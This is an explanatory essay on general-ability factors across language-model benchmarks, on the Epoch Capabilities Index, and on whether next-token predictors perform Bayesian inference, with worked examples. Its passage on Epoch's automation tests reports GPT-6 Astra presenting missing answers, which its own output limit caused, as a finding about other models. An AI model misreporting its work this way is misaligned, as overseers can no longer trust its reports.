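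In this example, the best weight for every test is ½. The 16 entries in the table add up to 10, so the variance of the weighted total is ½ × ½ × 10 = 2.5. This first component explains 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%, of the variance. The second component subtracts the arithmetic and puzzle scores from the two verbal scores. It explains another 22.5% and separates people who are better with words from people who are better with numbers and shapes.

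If *K* tests all correlate equally at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*. For four tests with a correlation of 0.5, the average in the table, the share is again 62.5%. Reporting a large share is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations.

Factor analysis, a related method, models only the variation in scores that the tests share, and treats the rest as error or as specific to one test. Its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from component analysis.

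In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on very different tests were positively correlated, and inferred that a single underlying ability, *g*, caused this. He thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned since. The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. Different sets of tests yield general factors that correlate with each other at over 0.95, and *g* predicts how well people do in education and at work.

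In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation of the correlations. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests then share about 36 skills, so if every skill counts equally, their scores correlate at about 36 / 60 = 0.6. The analysis will find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists. Other theorists think that abilities help each other grow during childhood, which would also produce positive correlations without a common cause.

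The general factor describes differences within a group, not the group's level of ability. A group of weak models could have a very strong general factor, while a group whose members all scored 100% on every test would have none, because there would be no differences to analyse.

### The same analysis for language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models. The journal version, published in 2024, starts with the scores of 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Many were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac removed models that looked redundant, partly by comparing their names, which left 591.

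Each model had 12 scores for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between scores were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, while in people it usually explains 40% to 50%.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit four groups of abilities beneath a general factor, but that model produced impossible negative variances, so they explored the data and fitted a different one. The tests they used were also rather alike. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them practically one test counted three times, and no test measured spatial ability. Similar content can't fully explain such high correlations, because the verbal parts of a standard adult intelligence test are also similar, yet they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Another likely reason is that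 models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more precise, and precise scores correlate more strongly than noisy ones.

Ilić and Gignac called what they found "artificial general ability". They left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement, like that of someone who does well in exams after studying every subject.

Their models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on that factor (roughly, its correlation with it) was above 0.76. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since a developer learns little more from ten tests that measure much the same thing than from one.

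They therefore adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. Combined, the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). These figures are uncertain because they come from ten models at most, but they show how a factor extracted from popular benchmarks could miss an ability that those benchmarks hardly test, even one that psychologists consider central to human intelligence.

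### A rise and a fall

Krakauer thinks claims about AGI should be claims about this statistical structure. If models were approaching general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, a single component should increasingly account for their scores. To test this, Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers 19 models with results on all five chosen benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

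Release dates account for part of that. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and pays for separate training data in mathematics and law. The models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 10, 35, 55 and 85 in law. The scores correlate at 0.997, although the work on one subject did not improve the other. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so a strong common factor remains among models of the same age.

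The "fall" in the paper's title is a drop in the share of variance explained by the first component, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger versions of the same kind of model, then began to specialise in areas such as programming and long reasoning. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, after September 2024.

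This evidence is thin. The 64% is based on four models, and each of the other groups has only seven, so one or two unusual models could make a large difference. Krakauer also compared the components with those in randomly shuffled scores and could not confirm a second component in any group large enough to test. The correlations could also have fallen without any specialisation, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink while random errors remain, which lowers the correlations.

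Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and reads this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the calculation would produce a similar average even without a trade-off. Removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally makes each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and if they vary equally, their average correlation must be about −1/4. However, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may be two clusters of ability beneath the general factor.

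Even a real fall in the correlation between scores wouldn't mean that models had become less general, in the sense of doing well at many tasks. Suppose that last year model A scored 40 in both mathematics and law, and model B scored 60 in both. This year A scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in law, and B scores 80 and 90. The correlation has fallen from 1 to −1, although both models have improved in both subjects.

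### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the common factor to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give. The correlation was nearly as high across categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within the same category (0.79).

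An ordinary average wouldn't work, because models from different years have taken different tests. Early models would score zero on the hardest new benchmarks, and recent ones would get nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

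score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α<sub>*b*</sub> determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when all the questions are about equally hard. The logistic function σ keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

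Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of σ(3 × 0.56) = σ(1.68), or 84%. GPT-4.5 gets exactly 50%, and GPT-4o gets σ(3 × −0.32), or 28%.

In practice, a computer works backwards from the known scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Many models have taken some of the same benchmarks, and this overlap makes it possible to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

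The data don't determine the scale's units or zero point. The predictions stay the same if one multiplies every capability and difficulty by 10, adds 100 to each, and divides the slopes by 10. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses different units, in which the leading models score above 160. It therefore makes no sense to say that a model with a score of 160 is twice as capable as one with a score of 80.

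Even the spacing between scores depends on the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. Stretching the upper part of the scale and bending the curve to compensate would give identical predictions, but the line would accelerate. To give the scale some outside meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. A gain of 0.55 units corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

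### The leftover dimension

The formula assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true and say they made the assumption for simplicity. Some of the formula's errors have a clear pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

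Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half of the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well at tasks such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

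Epoch's share of about half is much lower than Krakauer's 90%, which came from five mostly academic tests. Epoch's set also included video games, drawing objects in design software, and office work. The methods also differ, since Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, but a more varied set of tests should have a weaker general factor.

The same specialisation appears in the index's recent results. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Its overall score had risen to 166 by October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The index estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change older models' scores. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record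 174 and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

### Why would everything improve at once?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. The index measures something, since it predicts scores on many benchmarks, but high correlations alone don't show that it measures a single general ability.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

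Removing the effect of release dates, as Krakauer did, helps only partly, because models released in the same month still differ in size and in how much their developers spent. A rich company can buy more data on law, chemistry and programming than a poor one, and its model will lead in all three even if the subjects are unrelated. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of weights.

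But a general ability may also arise from size. If a larger model trained on ordinary web text improves at translation, arithmetic and answering questions, without its developer paying for each skill separately, the contingent explanation seems less plausible. Epoch points out that early language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks this way. More recent developments favour the contingent view. Developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, and Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers the Claude dimension only weak evidence, because specialised training could still help somewhat with other tasks.

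An experiment would be more informative than more correlations. A developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive extra training in one subject, such as chemistry, and then test both on law, music theory and games. If the copy with extra training did better on all three, the abilities would share a cause. Developers are better placed to run such comparisons than outside researchers, who mostly see finished models whose training differed in many ways.

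Another option is to test models on something unusual and see whether the index predicts the results. Epoch notes that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. It also notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could make the published tests unrepresentative.

The correlations depend on the choice of models as well as the choice of tests. One of the benchmarks in Epoch's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two the same way, so the wide range raises the correlations. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so tests are more likely to disagree about their order. The correlations are therefore least useful for choosing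 between two current leaders.

### Rating the demands of each question

All these methods infer a test's difficulty from how models perform on it. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues instead rated the questions themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or recognising what one doesn't know. A language model used the rubrics to give each question 18 levels, one for each demand. The team rated questions from 63 tasks this way and compared the levels with the results of 15 models. A model's ability on each demand is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

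Suppose a question about a drug dose requires level 4 medical knowledge but only level 1 arithmetic. A model with an ability of 5 in medical knowledge and 2 in arithmetic will probably answer it correctly. A model with 2 in medical knowledge and 5 in arithmetic will probably fail, even though the two models have the same total.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model would answer it correctly. It did better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, most of all on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. Because these predictions could have failed, their success supports the validity of the scales more than a high correlation between two existing benchmarks would.

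A question's levels also stay the same when stronger models arrive, unlike its estimated difficulty in the Epoch index. But a different team might have chosen a different set of demands from these 18. The scales also don't rule out a general ability, since a model that is strong on one may usually be strong on the rest, but they make it possible to see when a model is strong on some and weak on others.

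### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders used lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, so 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

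Some of the failures involved judgement more than skill. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models, rather than as a result of the limit it had set. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% figure doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier requirements first.

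In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, partly because Epoch had earlier removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts.

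The 17-point gap is a problem for treating the index as a measure of general usefulness. According to the formula, two models with the same capability should get the same score on any benchmark, apart from error. Some of the gap could be chance, because there were so few tasks, all from one organisation and marked by hand. It could also come from the abilities that Hong and colleagues found weak in October, such as learning a style from examples or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Benchmarks with computer-checkable answers are likely to neglect these abilities.

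GPT-6.2 Astra, however, came out ahead of Fable 5.2 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Astra ranked first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Astra and Fable 5.2 are close enough that the choice of tasks can decide which one ranks higher.

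## In what sense does a language model perform statistical inference?

Benchmark scores measure how well a model answers but provide little information about the kind of computation that produces the answers. Critics who call language models statistical predictors are describing that computation. Their description is accurate for a model that has only been pretrained, but the best possible prediction requires more than knowing which words tend to occur together.

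### What the training loss rewards

The pretraining penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text, token *i* follows with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the model gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*. The average penalty is

−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *q<sub>i</sub>* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *q<sub>i</sub>*).

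The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* for every token. The model therefore does best on average by giving the true probabilities, conditional on all the text so far.

Those probabilities can depend on things that the text never mentions. Imagine training data made up of records of coin tosses. For each record, someone took a coin from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half have two heads, then tossed it many times. One record begins with three heads. A two-headed coin always produces this beginning, and a fair coin produces it with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The two kinds of coin were equally likely at the start, so the chance that this one is two-headed is

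1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9.

The next toss is certain to be a head if the coin is two-headed, and has an even chance if it is fair. The best forecast of another head is therefore

8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

Counting heads in the record doesn't give this number. All three tosses were heads, so counting would forecast another head with certainty, and a model that made that forecast would incur an infinite penalty the first time a tail came up. If the fourth toss is a tail, heads make up three quarters of the record, but the best forecast of a head falls to 1/2, because only a fair coin can land tails.

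This procedure is Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the evidence (giving the posterior), and averages their forecasts using the new weights. Ordinary text has hidden causes too. The next line in a ferry company's log depends on whether the summer or winter timetable applies. The timetable may never be named in the log, but it can be inferred from the earlier departures.

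A model could still get 17/18 without representing coins. On average, 17 of every 18 records that begin with three heads continue with a fourth, so a table of counts from all the records would contain the right answer. But the table quickly becomes too large as the beginnings get longer. There are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible beginnings of 40 tosses, and almost any long passage of ordinary text is new. To predict well in these cases, a model needs a method that works on beginnings that were not in its training data.

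### Learning a task from the prompt

Given "Lima: Peru. Cairo: Egypt. Oslo:", a language model will usually continue with "Norway", although the prompt doesn't state the task and the model's weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a larger version of the coin problem. Documents tend to keep to one subject and format, so to predict one well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. The examples in a prompt are evidence about a hidden concept they share, just as the three heads are evidence about the coin.

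Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts of this kind. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt and shared some quirks of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. The experiment shows that in-context learning can arise this way, but not that GPT-3, which learned from messier text, acquired the ability for the same reason.

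### The "wind tunnel" experiments

Nobody knows the ideal probabilities for ordinary text, so a model can't be checked against them. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, therefore devised artificial tasks, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", for which they could calculate the ideal forecast. They also proved the general version of the coin result: whatever the type of network, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real network will learn that forecast, so they tested this by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 2.7 million weights each.

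In one task, a secret code matched each of 20 symbols with a different partner. A transformer received the matches one at a time and predicted the next partner. After 12 matches, eight partners remain, so the ideal prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, an uncertainty of log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. Each sequence used a new code from about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities, too many to memorise. On average, the transformer's uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits.

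This task has an easy solution, spreading the probability evenly over the unused partners, so a near-perfect result is only modest evidence of inference. In a harder task, a hidden process jumps at random between five states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The network receives the probabilities for a new process at the start of each sequence, then has to update the odds of every state as symbols arrive. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the training length. The error grew to 0.029 bits at 50 steps, which is still small, but an exact method would work equally well at any length.

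The type of network mattered even when the training loss was the same. In a separate comparison, an LSTM, an older design, did about as well as a transformer on the codes but missed by 0.41 bits on the hidden process, compared with 0.049 for the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the transformer's forecasts match those of Bayesian inference about the hidden code or state.

The coin problem also involves deciding what kind of source produced the data. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested this with codes on the numbers 0 to 15. Half of the codes were rotations, which add a fixed amount to every number and wrap round after 15, and the rest were arbitrary. There are 16 rotations but about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible codes, so three matches that fit the same rotation raise the probability that the code is a rotation from 50% to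 99.5%. Other versions replaced rotations with a different kind of rule, and some gave the numbers new labels in every sequence. The table shows the average errors in bits.

| Rule to be recognised | Ordinary numbers | New labels in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols swap places in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Add a fixed amount | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a fixed amount | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Multiply, then add | 1.11 | |

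In the rotation task, a header defined the new labels, so an ideal reasoner would have done as well with them as with the old ones. The transformer failed, and one with 112 times as many weights did barely better (1.17 bits). A network trained only to decode the header succeeded every time, so the difficulty was in combining decoding with arithmetic. Training on log loss produced nearly ideal inference for some rules and none for others, and more weights didn't always help. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether a different training method would help.

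Dalal and colleagues also gave five commercial models the swapping task as text. The models' uncertainty fell as matches accumulated, as it should, but their average errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are rough because they could see only the five most likely tokens for some models and drew only 20 samples from others. Unlike the small transformer, the commercial models had not trained on this exact task.

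### Evidence against an exact Bayesian reading

A Bayesian forecaster can't learn anything about a coin from tosses that it merely imagines. After three heads, the forecast for the fourth toss is 17/18. Suppose the forecaster imagines that toss before forecasting the fifth. An imagined head would raise the forecast to 33/34, and an imagined tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

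17/18 × 33/34 + 1/18 × 1/2 = 17/18,

the same as before. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models forecast as a Bayesian would. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin, had it generate more, and checked whether its forecasts drifted. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models fell outside that range more often. Most models also failed a version of the test with bell-curve data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They warned against uses such as filling in the missing patients in a drug trial, because the conclusion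 could depend on the order in which the model generated them.

The tests assume that the order of the data carries no information. This is true of coin tosses, but people who make up a list of tosses switch between heads and tails too often, and lists on web pages end or change subject. A perfect Bayesian predictor of web text would allow for these possibilities, so its forecasts could drift for good reason. The results therefore refute the claim that models treat such data as the statistician does, but the models could still be Bayesian predictors with different assumptions. Falck and colleagues themselves kept the runs short because a general-purpose model might switch to another task partway through. If the chance of switching is 1% per toss, the chance of switching at least once in 100 tosses is 63%.

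*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary setting, in which Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models don't perform exact Bayesian inference, since reordering the examples changes a model's probabilities. They measure how much extra loss these deviations cause. The extra loss was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 after 256 observations. Almost any sensible method gives similar forecasts with that much data, so their comparison on short sequences is more informative. On those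 sequences, the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies, which give zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet.

Judging a forecast also requires a prior. In the coin problem, the bag supplies it. *BayesBench* (2026) instead assumes that every degree of bias is equally likely, which makes the best forecast (1 + heads) / (2 + tosses), or 4/5 after three heads in three tosses. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly update correctly and go wrong because they start from biased priors. In the *BayesBench* tests, smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. One possible reason for the overly extreme forecasts is that the prompt asked models to "predict the next flip", which a model trained to give correct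 answers might take as a request to name the more likely side.

### Solomonoff induction

The coin problem comes with two hypotheses, but in 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method for cases where nobody has supplied a list of hypotheses. Soatto's *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* summarises the method as running every possible program and averaging the outcomes of those that reproduce the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Suppose the data are 0101010101, and that a program that repeats "01" forever takes 20 bits, while one that prints these ten digits and then only 1s takes 35. Both fit the data, but the first has 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, times the weight of the second, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next digit.

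*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that if a computable process with complexity *K* generates the data, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff induction's predictions add up to no more than a fixed multiple of *K*, however long the sequence. The errors must therefore approach zero as the sequence grows. However, no computer can carry out the method.

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) hypothesizes that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other predictors do. Some evidence comes from *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), whose results suggest that networks can learn fairly universal ways of predicting when trained on the output of randomly generated programs. A language model trains on human writing, however, so its prior depends more on what people write about than on the length of programs.

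It is also unclear how much of the guarantee an approximation keeps. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 argument that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves a finite bound for predictors whose average loss is close enough to the ideal, but the ideal cannot be computed, so nobody can measure how close a given language model comes to it. The comparison is mainly useful for showing that predicting the next symbol does not limit a system to low ability, since even AIXI, the theoretical top scorer, relies on such a predictor.

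### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also make files smaller. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that the best code gives an event with probability *p* about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so likely events get short codes. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this code length is the training loss.

In the ferry example from the first section, the model assigned "six" the stretch from 0.30 to 0.52 on a line from 0 to 1. The full stop had a probability of 0.50, so it takes the first half of that stretch, from 0.30 to 0.41. The binary digits 0101 stand for the numbers from 0.3125 to 0.375, which all lie inside this half, so these four digits are enough to send "six" and the full stop. A receiver with the same model can rebuild the stretches and read off the words. If the model had assigned this ending a higher probability, its stretch would have been wider and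 the code could have been shorter.

One can also turn a compressor into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did this by adding each possible next token to a text and comparing the compressed lengths. If adding "noon" produces a file one bit shorter than adding "dawn", "noon" counts as twice as likely. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a more exact construction, which in effect feeds random bits to the decompressor and measures how often each text comes out. A text with an *n*-bit code has a probability of at least 2<sup>−*n*</sup>.

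Delétang and colleagues also showed experimentally that language models work as general-purpose compressors, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) recounts. The result depends on leaving the model's size out of the compressed size. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and the receiver needs the model to decode the file. For a short file, the model is larger than the space saved.

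In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a huge body of data (Pachocki, 2026). He proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right token probability 0.30 would have a perplexity of 1/0.30, or about 3.3, as if it were choosing between 3.3 equally likely tokens.

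### What reinforcement learning changes

Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss is an excellent research tool but takes no account of reinforcement learning. In his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's, and much of its 22-point gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. How well recent models predict text therefore doesn't reflect a large part of what they can do.

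Reinforcement learning also changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. Under log loss, a model does best by giving "heads" a probability of 0.75. Now suppose it must name a side and gets a reward of 1 for being right. If it says "heads" with probability *q*, its expected reward is

0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.25 + 0.5*q*,

which is highest when *q* = 1. The ideal model now says "heads" every time. Its output no longer estimates how often heads come up, or what a person would write, but is the choice that earns the most.

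Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the pretrained model gives "six" 0.60 and "noon" 0.40, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.4, "six" ends up with

0.60 × 12.2 / (0.60 × 12.2 + 0.40) = 0.95.

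This has the same form as the coin calculation, except that the reward replaces the evidence. One can still call it inference, but it is inference about which answers would score well.

The change is visible in calibration. A model is calibrated if answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Scoring rules contribute to the problem because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty.

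*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes an obstacle to correcting poor calibration with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, and the answers sampled for the study didn't vary enough in confidence for rewards to favour well-calibrated ones. In models that reason before answering, confidence varies little because the answer follows from the reasoning. Once the reasoning has concluded that a ferry leaves at six, the model will almost certainly answer "six", even if the reasoning was weak. The model's uncertainty then appears only when repeated runs reach different conclusions.

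Developers can reduce overconfidence by changing what they reward. If a model had to state a probability and its reward were the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, its best answer after three heads would again be 17/18. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues fine-tuned models to produce outputs in specified proportions (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, 2026). The skill carried over to other tasks that call for random or varied output, though some models became worse at arithmetic.

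### Where the randomness enters

Apart from small rounding differences between computers, a language model gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same input. Kim and colleagues could therefore read the exact probability of each answer without drawing samples. The only random step is picking a token from those probabilities, and operators can switch that randomness off.

The way the software picks tokens can also make the output frequencies differ from a good forecast. If a model gives "heads" the correct probability of 17/18, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 17:1 to 289:1, so the software outputs "heads" in 289 cases out of 290. With the random draw switched off, it outputs "heads" every time. The network computes the same forecast in both cases. The "stochastic" in the critics' phrase "stochastic parrot" refers to the random draw, which is optional, but their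 main objection, that the model has no access to meaning, would apply equally to a model that never used one.

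## Does next-token prediction rule out understanding or reasoning?

The objection about meaning is older than the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system trained only to predict text can learn what the text means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker wants to get across. They define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is an expression, and the intent behind it concerns an actual window. A language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that the model can't learn to pair the two, however much text it processes. They argue that it can't learn the conventional meanings of words either, since these also connect language to things outside it.

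### The octopus

In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because small talk only has to be friendly and coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can't build the device, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes somebody meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus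 can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

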